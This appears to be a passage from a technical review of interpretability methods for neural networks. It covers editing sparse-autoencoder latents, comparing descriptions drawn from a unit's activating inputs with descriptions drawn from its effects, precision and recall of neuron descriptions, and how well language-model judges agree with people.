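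The method is designed for photographs of similar things, such as bird species, where two latents can be active on nearly the same images and in the same places. One might respond to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density. Heatmaps of the two would look nearly the same, because a heatmap only shows where a latent is active.

The SAE works on the activations of a vision transformer, which has a vector $h$ for each of 256 patches of the photograph. At a given patch, the chosen latent has activation $z$, and its direction in the decoder is $w$. The edit works as follows:

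1. Multiply $z$ by a factor $\gamma$. A factor of 0 removes the latent, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles it.
2. Decode the list of latents before and after this change, and take the difference. The decoder only adds up weighted directions, so everything else cancels and $(\gamma - 1)\,z\,w$ remains.
3. Add the difference to the original vector:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w$$

4. Run the altered vectors through the rest of the vision model, and have a separately trained decoder draw the resulting image.

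The researchers avoid the simpler method of replacing $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction from the altered list, because an SAE never rebuilds $h$ exactly and the picture would mix the SAE's errors with the effect of the edit. They also leave most patches unchanged, editing only the smallest set that holds at least 80 per cent of the latent's total activation in the photograph, with a minimum of four patches.

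In one example, comparing the photographs that activated a latent most and least suggested that it responds to pale tail feathers, but the birds also differed in how they held their tails and whether they were flying. When the pictures were redrawn with a higher activation, the tail became whiter. This is evidence that the latent responds to colour rather than pose or flight.

To test whether such pictures improve predictions, Gu and colleagues asked a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra), rather than people, which of two new photographs activated the latent more. They tested 1,000 latents for each dataset and vision model, with five pairs of photographs per latent. The vision model represented the two photographs in each pair similarly overall, but one activated the latent less than 15 per cent as strongly as the other. The similarity makes this task harder than the usual matching task,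 where the two photographs may have little in common.

The table shows the results for latents of DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

| What the language model saw | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A written description based on top examples | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top examples and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
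| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

On NABirds, the reconstructions added about two points, whether or not the predictor also saw low-activation examples. Low-activation examples alone added nearly seven points, which fits the benefit that people got from them in the laboratory. They are also much easier to obtain than reconstructions, since a researcher only has to look at the low end of the activation ranking.

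On ImageNet, adding reconstructions to the top examples lowered the score by 3.3 points. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the stronger photograph easier to identify from ordinary examples. This could explain why the reconstructions didn't help, but not why they lowered the score. With SigLIP 2, another vision model, adding reconstructions raised the ImageNet score by half a point. It also raised the scores of both models on all three collections of bird and car images, by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

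A smaller comparison with 200 latents raises doubts about whether the reconstructions lead to better names. When the predictor saw the images directly, adding reconstructions to the high and low examples raised its score from 69.4 to 72.9 per cent. When it saw only a sentence that the same model had written from those images, the score went from 67.3 to 67.1 per cent. So the reconstructions helped the model compare images but not write a more useful description.

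The experiment also tests something different from the covering task. The intervention is part of the explanation, and the predictor still only compares two ordinary photographs, without having to predict the effect of a change.

The redrawn image may not show what activates the latent, because the image decoder can add content of its own, as a learned prior does in synthetic visualization. When the researchers fed the edited pictures back into the vision model, the latent moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for random movements. The figure was 87 per cent for latents computed from the token that summarizes the whole image. The researchers changed those latents indirectly, through many patch latents at once.

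One reason for the mismatch is that the encoder determines which images activate the latent, while the edit uses the decoder direction $w$. The picture therefore shows what the latent contributes to later computation, which can differ from what activates it. In language models, researchers can measure how often the two differ.

### What activates a unit and what the unit does

A language model predicts the next token, so a unit that detects a property of the text so far may raise the probability of quite different words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives an example from Gemma-2-2B. The words that most activate one latent include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", while the tokens most associated with its output are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". Together they suggest that the latent detects an event and makes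 words for its timing more likely, as in "election year". The top examples alone would have led to the name "events", which is correct but leaves out the latent's effect.

That example comes from a summary of a larger study by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They compared descriptions based on top-activating text with descriptions based on two kinds of evidence about a unit's effects.

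*Vocabulary projection* needs no text at all. A unit has a direction $v$ that it adds to the model's activations, and the last step of the model is a matrix $W_U$ that converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying that step directly to the unit's direction gives

$$w_{\text{tokens}} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before this step. The highest scores belong to the tokens that the unit promotes most, if later layers don't interfere. *Token change* includes those layers. The researchers ran 32 random pieces of text through the model, forced the unit to a high activation, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. In each case, a language model turned the list of tokens into a description.

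The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that, according to the description, should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random units. A language model then used the description to pick which of the three sets of text came from amplifying the described unit. Random guessing would be correct 33 per cent of the time.

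These are the pass rates for SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, from the activations that it carries between layers, and for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct:

| Units | Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma latents | top examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemma latents | vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Gemma latents | token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemma latents | all three | 66.6% | 64.9% |
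| Llama neurons | top examples | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Llama neurons | vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama neurons | token change | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| Llama neurons | all three | 86.2% | 41.8% |

The gap is clearest in the Llama neurons. Descriptions from top examples passed the input test 86 per cent of the time but identified the neuron's effect barely more often than guessing would. Someone could therefore know quite well when a neuron is active but have almost no idea what it contributes. No method scored above 46 per cent on the output test for these neurons, so part of the problem may be that a single neuron changes the text too little for anyone to recognize its effect.

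Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarize their results by saying that top examples do better on the input test, while token change and vocabulary projection do better on the output test. The first finding holds throughout, but the second has exceptions. For latents from the activations that Llama-3.1 8B carries between layers, top examples scored 71.8 per cent on the output test, the same as token change and well above vocabulary projection at 64.2. Combining the three sources is safer, since the combined descriptions did well on both tests for most kinds of unit.

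Both tests rely on language models, and the researchers call the output test fairly noisy. They also had six graduate students rate descriptions of 100 Gemma latents. The students also found top examples better for inputs and the combination best overall, but vocabulary projection did slightly worse on outputs than expected from the automatic test. People may struggle to notice a small shift in tone or topic across a dozen short texts.

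Output evidence can also help when a latent has no top examples. In some of the Gemma SAEs, up to 29 per cent of latents were "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activated them. About 1,600 candidate prompts were composed from each dead latent's promoted tokens. At least one prompt activated the latent in 62 per cent of cases for SAEs trained on the activations between layers, and in 9 per cent for SAEs trained on multilayer perceptrons. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, so they show that the latent can be active but give little evidence of when it would be active in ordinary text.

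### When the two descriptions disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma latents by hand, using only latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the latents. For 23 per cent, they covered different aspects that made sense together, such as events and dates. For another 23 per cent, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for 13 per cent the two had no clear relation. Since the sample left out latents that failed either test, disagreement may be more common among latents in general.

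The layer matters a great deal. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and gave each latent two scores. Both use the list of 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for the latent. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are also on this list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

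where $T$ contains the top-activating tokens and $\ell$ is the list. The output score measures how far amplifying the latent makes a token from the list likely to come next after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in between had low scores on both. Few latents scored high on both. This makes sense if early layers mostly identify what is in the input and late layers mostly prepare the output. An input score of zero means only that the tokens in a latent's top examples differ from those it promotes, so the examples may still share a pattern.

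A good name for a latent can lead to a wrong prediction. A latent in layer 8 of one of the models activates on "primary", and the tokens on its list are also versions of "primary". Amplifying it at moderate strengths had no clear effect on the topic of the model's text. At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", when someone might have expected it to write "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but amplifying it at the right strength made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

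Arad and colleagues applied this distinction to *steering*, which means amplifying a latent to push the model's text towards a concept. Steering worked two to three times as well when they kept only latents with high output scores. Earlier researchers had often chosen latents for steering by their top examples, which may explain some of the disappointing results with SAEs.

Both scores depend on the list of promoted tokens, so they can miss other kinds of effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent can help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to without matching any recognizable token on either side. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) warns that at some intervention strengths the output may not change in the way a latent's activations and description suggest, and the "primary" latent is consistent with that warning.

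The inputs that activate a feature sometimes do indicate what changing it will do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited driving scenes by adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, or by turning a green light red, and recorded which SAE latents in the driving model responded. They then amplified the latents that responded most to each edit and measured how hard the car braked. Latents that responded more to the edit also tended to increase braking more. Because the researchers edited the scene itself, other objects that usually appear with stop signs could not explain the response. However, they did not test latents that responded less, and they measured only braking, which two latents with quite different roles could affect in the same way.

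## What a description drawn from top examples misses

Someone who uses an interpreted unit often sees only a short description, such as "landing gear" or "days of the week", that a person or a language model wrote from the unit's top-activating examples. The description is a claim about what the unit detects, so it can be wrong about inputs that the writer never saw.

### From five excerpts to a sentence

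In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the procedure. For each neuron, the team selected the five excerpts with the highest single activations from 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens. They gave GPT-4 these five excerpts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

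The inactive tokens in those five excerpts were GPT-4's only evidence of what doesn't activate the neuron. If all five excerpts mention dogs, the descriptions "dogs", "pets" and "animals" fit them equally well. The description GPT-4 writes can therefore be too broad, fitting inputs that don't activate the neuron, or too narrow, leaving out inputs that do.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that most descriptions that fail in practice are either too broad or too narrow. "Birds" is too broad for a neuron that activates only on flying birds. A description of a polysemantic neuron is too narrow if it names just one of the things the neuron responds to.

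Two quantities measure these errors. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the unit and $D$ the set of inputs that the description fits. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|D|}$$

A narrow description lowers recall, the share of activating inputs that the description matches, while a broad one lowers precision, the share of matching inputs that activate the unit.

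Some SAE papers call the second quantity the feature's *sensitivity*, which is confusing because statisticians use that word as another name for recall, and here the quantity is the description's precision. The term fits if the latent is treated as the detector. A medical test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, so a latent's sensitivity is the share of inputs with the described property that activate it. The same share is called precision when the description is treated as a prediction of when the latent activates.

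### Perfect recall and poor precision

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of a million inputs, and its description fits all 100 but also 900 others.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits | 100 | 900 |
| Description doesn't fit | 0 | 999,000 |

Recall is 100/100, or 100 per cent, and precision is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. A third measure, the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables, depends on both errors. With $P$ for the share of all inputs in a set,

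$$r = \frac{P(A\cap D) - P(A)\,P(D)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\;P(D)\,(1-P(D))}} \approx 0.32$$

When the unit is rarely active and the description fits few inputs, this is very nearly the square root of recall times precision, which here is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.1}$, or about 0.32.

Suppose a researcher checks the description by showing people the unit's top examples and asking whether it fits them. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this is perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions. Everyone says yes, so the description gets a perfect score. But the raters saw only inputs from $A$, so the score estimates recall. They never saw the 900 inputs that make the description a poor one, and even a description as vague as "a photograph" would have received a perfect score.

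Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that activates on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table shows intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs in both $A$ and $D$ divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
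| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

The raters' score can overstate recall because it covers only the strongest activations. For the imaginary dog-face unit, the raters' score would be 100 per cent, but the true recall would be 0.5 per cent.

### Testing the metrics with altered labels

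Researchers have scored descriptions with many metrics, often without explaining their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 metrics and gave them two tests. In both, they started with a correct description of a neuron and labels recording whether the description fit each input. They then made the labels worse and checked whether the score fell.

The missing labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, as if the description were too broad. Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a fall counts if it is more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score falls that much for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests, both on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

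Five metrics passed, two gave inconclusive results and eleven failed. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Positive labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
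| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half the sample from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Most failures occur because the neurons are rarely active. For simulated neurons active on more than 10 per cent of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test. For rarer ones, the inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description far outnumber all others. In the example with a million inputs, the description is 99.91 per cent accurate, but a description that fitted no inputs would be 99.99 per cent accurate. This is a serious problem for rarely active units such as SAE latents.

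Correlation passes because, for a rare on-off unit, it is about the square root of recall times precision, so the same proportional drop in either lowers it equally. If the description starts out perfect, halving either one lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.71, however rare the unit is. Correlation can also use the actual activations, so nobody has to choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active.

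The correlation fails as a test if researchers compute it on the wrong sample. As a shortcut, they often take half the inputs from the top of the ranking and half at random. If they take 25 of each in the million-input example, the random half has about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the 900 inputs that the description wrongly covers, so the correlation will nearly always look perfect.

The failure of AUC matters for the experiments in which people chose between two images, because Oikarinen and colleagues class the matching task used by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel as a close relative of AUC. AUC is the chance that a random activating input ranks above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. A participant who knew only the description from the million-input example, and chose between an activating image and a random inactive one, would be right about 99.95 per cent of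 the time. People could therefore score highly on matching tasks with far too broad an idea of the unit.

Researchers who generate new inputs from a description, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for their input test, know that the description fits those inputs, but they don't know which other inputs it fits. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour narrow descriptions.

The researchers acknowledge that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Random extra labels also only crudely imitate an overly broad description, since broadening "dogs" to "animals" adds cats and bears rather than random pictures. The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. In a separate comparison, they used neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and measured how consistently each metric scored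 correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, where 1 is perfect and random scores give about 0. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on the half-top sample scored 0.66.

### What raters find across the whole range

Computing a full correlation requires a judgement on every input, and having people label 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the correlation from 180 images.

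Random sampling would waste most of those 180. If a description fits one image in a thousand, a random sample of this size contains no fitting image about five times in six. The researchers instead use *importance sampling*, which picks informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. The ideal probability of picking image $i$ is

$$q^*(x_i) \propto \left|\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i\,\right|$$

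where $\bar a_i$ is the standardized activation and $\bar c_i$ the standardized label. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, supplies a guess. One draw in five ignores the guess and picks from all images equally. Dividing each image's contribution by how much the procedure favoured it removes the bias.

Raters also make mistakes. The researchers estimated that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23 per cent of the time. At that rate, most "yes" answers for a rare property are wrong. If one image in a thousand has the property and a single rater labels a million images, about 770 of the "yes" answers will be right and about 230,000 will be wrong.

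They therefore had three people judge each image and used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior probability that the description fits. With a prior of 5 per cent, three "yes" answers give a probability of 66 per cent and two out of three give 15 per cent, although a majority vote would count both as a yes. In the main analysis, the prior came from SigLIP's estimate for each image.

Together the two techniques cut the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered descriptions from five automatic methods for 100 neurons in a late layer of each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table shows the average correlation between descriptions and activations for each way of setting the prior.

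| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, fixed prior | Transformer, fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| DnD | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD use large language models and can write much richer descriptions, but they did no better than the simpler methods. The researchers think this is partly because MAIA and DnD focus on the inputs with the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and partly because the quality is uneven.

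The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its concepts, and SigLIP also supplied the prior. *Beyond Top Activations* shows in its detailed results that the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks and is no longer statistically significant with the fixed prior, which leaves the judgements to people.

All the correlations are low. For a rare on-off unit, a correlation of 0.2 would correspond to 20 per cent recall and 20 per cent precision. The correlations are low partly because raters made errors and partly because each description was limited to one concept. When Linear Explanations could combine several weighted concepts, averaging 4.7 per neuron, its score in an automatic evaluation of the ResNet-50 rose from 0.24 to 0.38. These longer descriptions are more accurate but harder for people to understand. The study covers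 only late-layer neurons in two classifiers. The researchers suspect that methods based on top examples would do better on SAE latents, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things.

### How GPT-4's descriptions held up

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The test used 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own evaluation, which put them in the top 0.6 per cent.

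To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description fitted that text. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed faulty or ambiguous ones.

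GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 (the share of text matching a description that activated the neuron) and an average recall of 0.50 (the share of text activating the neuron that matched its description). The neuron described as "days of the week" was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", and the neuron for four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did capture something about the neurons. The recall measure is strict because it counts any activation above zero, and descriptions drawn from top examples often fit weak activations badly.

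OpenAI's scores did not reveal these errors. Each score was a correlation over ten excerpts, five from the top and five chosen at random, and a sample like that hides poor precision. Across the 300 neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 scores from the new test.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Neurons chosen because their measured activations tracked the property had much larger effects, so the layers contained suitable neurons that the descriptions mostly failed to identify. Even with these neurons,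 changing the answer required replacing the activations of hundreds at once.

Some of the trouble came from vague wording. One description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader can't tell whether it covers question marks. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and their precision is undefined until someone decides what counts as related.

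These results come from early work on automatic description, which used an older model to describe the neurons of another older model. Using a better model to write the descriptions wouldn't eliminate the errors, because the same five excerpts still wouldn't show what leaves the neuron inactive.

### When similar text leaves a latent inactive

A description may have low precision because it is too broad or because the latent fails to respond to inputs that resemble its examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the second cause in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the written description.

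One study gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate a latent and had it write ten similar texts. Ten of the excerpts were the latent's top activating examples, and five came from a sample weighted towards stronger activations. The study defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, the researchers also gave the model an automatically generated description of the latent, and the new texts activated the latent less often. They attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise.

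The main test used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B. Most latents scored well on sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning that text similar to their examples activated them at most half the time. Of those, 23 were at 0.2 or less. A clear pattern in the examples therefore usually, but not always, meant that similar text would activate the latent.

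The language model's imitations might have failed to activate the latent only because they were poor. Annotators checked this by comparing single texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83 per cent for texts that did activate it. Either these latents skip some inputs arbitrarily, or they respond to a detail that people don't see. In both cases, someone who studied the examples would wrongly expect the failed texts to activate the latent.

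One known cause of skipped inputs is *feature absorption*. An SAE's training rewards it for keeping few latents active, so a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra if a more specific algebra latent is active there. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more latents, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million.

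These averages are probably better than they would be for latents in general. Tian and colleagues left out latents that activated too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the excerpts were shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the million-latent SAE remained. The new texts also stay close to the examples, while a written description usually applies to more cases and so has more chances to be wrong.

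### Where an incomplete description is good enough

Huang and colleagues accept that descriptions like GPT-4's can help people explore hypotheses about a model, but they object to people basing decisions on them without knowing their error rates. A researcher with hundreds of thousands of units needs some way to choose which to examine, and a wrong description used for that purpose wastes little more than the time it takes to test the unit.

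*Beyond Top Activations* used descriptions to search the ResNet-50 for neurons that could recognize classes from other image collections. For each class, the researchers took the neuron whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well its activation picked out images of that class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, neurons found through Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.79, and those found through DnD had 0.70, where chance is 0.5. So descriptions with low correlations still led to neurons that performed well above chance. The AUC was computed from the neurons' activations on labelled images, so measuring it did not require assuming that the descriptions were accurate.

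Newer systems test the description as they write it. The LessWrong forum post *automating interpretability with agents* describes agents that form a hypothesis from a latent's examples, test it on inputs from across the activation range and on similar inputs that don't activate the latent, and then revise it.

Without such tests, a description's usefulness depends on which of the two errors matters. Suppose an auditor uses a latent named "harmful request" to search a model's conversations. To treat an active latent as a sign of a harmful request, the auditor needs the description to have high recall, meaning that most texts that activate the latent are harmful requests. To be sure of finding the harmful requests, the auditor needs it to have high precision, meaning that most harmful requests activate the latent. With the numbers from the million-input example, every text that activated the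 latent would be a harmful request, but the latent would be inactive on 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests. Raters who had seen only its top examples would have given the description the highest score.

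## Can language models stand in for human judges?

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of Inception V1 with human judges would cost $25,000, which works out to about $3.60 per unit. At that rate, testing the 425,984 SAE latents mentioned earlier would cost about $1.5 million, and those latents cover just one language model. Researchers who want a score for every latent therefore use a program as the judge, usually another language model.

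### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and they also automated the test of each description. Their test is a version of forward simulation in which a language model replaces the person.

1. One language model, the explainer, reads excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and writes a description.
2. Another, the simulator, reads the description and a set of excerpts without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
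3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the true ones $a_t$, over all tokens $t$ in all the excerpts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. The simulator doesn't have to get the scale right, because doubling all its predictions leaves $r$ unchanged. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.160 on a sample of 400 of these neurons.

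Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token, and Paulo and Belrose note that only fairly large models give meaningful results. In two later tests, *detection* and *fuzzing*, the model answers yes or no instead. The table compares them with the intruder task discussed earlier, which doesn't need a description of the feature.

| Test | What the judge sees | What the judge decides | Score from guessing |
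|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a description and plain text | how active the unit is on each token | 0 |
| Detection | a description and plain text | whether any token activates the unit | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | a description and text with some tokens marked | whether the marked tokens fit the description | 0.5 |
| Intruder | five excerpts and no description | which excerpt doesn't activate the unit | 0.2 |

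Researchers often score detection and fuzzing by balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's success on the two kinds of excerpt:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{active}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{inactive})\big]$$

If 20 of 25 excerpts activate the unit, a judge who always says yes is right 80 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of detection. The explainer received 15 excerpts about bowls, tubes and the craters of the Moon, in which a latent was active on words such as "round" and "circular". It described the latent as active on words for round or circular shapes. The judge then received this description and 15 new excerpts, and had to list those that would activate the latent. One mentions a watch with a circular bezel, which clearly fits the description. Another mentions the eleventh round of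 a sporting series, which doesn't fit but might still activate the latent if the latent responds to the word "round" in any sense.

Fuzzing is meant to be more precise, since the judge has to consider particular tokens. But in the fuzzing tests that Chen examined, the latent didn't activate anywhere in the excerpts where the correct answer was "no", so a judge could often answer correctly from the topic, even if the description picked out the wrong words.

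### An image-similarity model as the participant

For vision models, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* automates the forced-choice task itself. It replaces the human judge with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. DreamSim isn't a language model, and the method uses no written descriptions.

Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a query and the images in a set. The program calculates how much closer each query is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

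$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

It then converts the difference between the two queries into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into one half, which is chance, and this happens when the two queries resemble the references equally well. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The only adjustable number is $\alpha$, which the researchers set using human results for 5 per cent of the tested units. An earlier attempt, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared each query with its single most similar reference instead of averaging over all of them.

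The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. Each human score comes from about 30 responses, so even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

The researchers also tested whether the program could predict human results in advance. For Inception V1 and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the usual experiment with 236 people. People did best on the units the program had scored highest and worst on those it had scored lowest, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation on these new data was 0.85.

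This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception V1 scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The human study of nine networks had found no relation between accuracy and interpretability when the references were photographs. Much of the difference between networks came from a subset of units with scores close to chance. Wider layers tended to score higher, which is consistent with the idea that layers with more units are less likely to combine several features in one unit.

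In an exploratory comparison, SAE latents scored no better than the original layer's units. However, people in experiments by Colin and colleagues found features from dictionary learning easier to interpret than neurons. The matching task may be too easy to show the difference.

The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through its training. Its units scored above chance before training had begun, so a unit's top examples can show a recognizable pattern even when the unit has learned nothing. These untrained units seemed to depend heavily on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data and then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple properties such as colours, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

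The program closely reproduces people's performance, so it also reproduces the weaknesses of the task. Like the participants, it could choose correctly for a feather unit just by matching birds with birds.

### How closely language models agree with people

Measuring similarity works less well for judging text. Paulo and Belrose tried a small model that measures how alike two excerpts are, and its scores for SAE latents had a correlation of only 0.48 with human scores. They suspect that the model compares whole excerpts and mostly ignores the token that activates the latent.

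Language models were much better stand-ins for people on the intruder task. Across 56 latents, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was 0.85. It compares only the order of the latents, from easiest to hardest. Most latents seemed clearer to people than to the model, so in this task the model was apparently not relying on patterns too subtle for people to see.

How closely a model's scores match human scores depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8b, the smallest one tested, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.64. The four larger models correlated with people at 0.77 to 0.84, and slightly more strongly with one another, at 0.85 to 0.91. The larger models may share habits that people lack, but the human scores were also noisier, since people saw only 10 to 20 trials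 per latent and the models saw 100. Paulo and Belrose were the human judges, so the agreement may not extend to people who have never worked with latents.

Jin and colleagues gave the detection task to three outside annotators. Each annotator looked at the activating excerpts for 30 latents, wrote their own descriptions and predicted which of 15 new excerpts would activate each latent. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time. By chance, two judges who each said yes to a random third of the excerpts would agree only 56 per cent of the time.

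The correlation between the human and automatic scores for each latent was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. This is compatible with the high rate of matching answers because each latent's score depends on only 15 answers, so one different answer can change it by almost seven percentage points. If most latents score about the same, a dozen different answers out of an annotator's 450 are enough to change how the latents rank.

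### Judges can share a mistake

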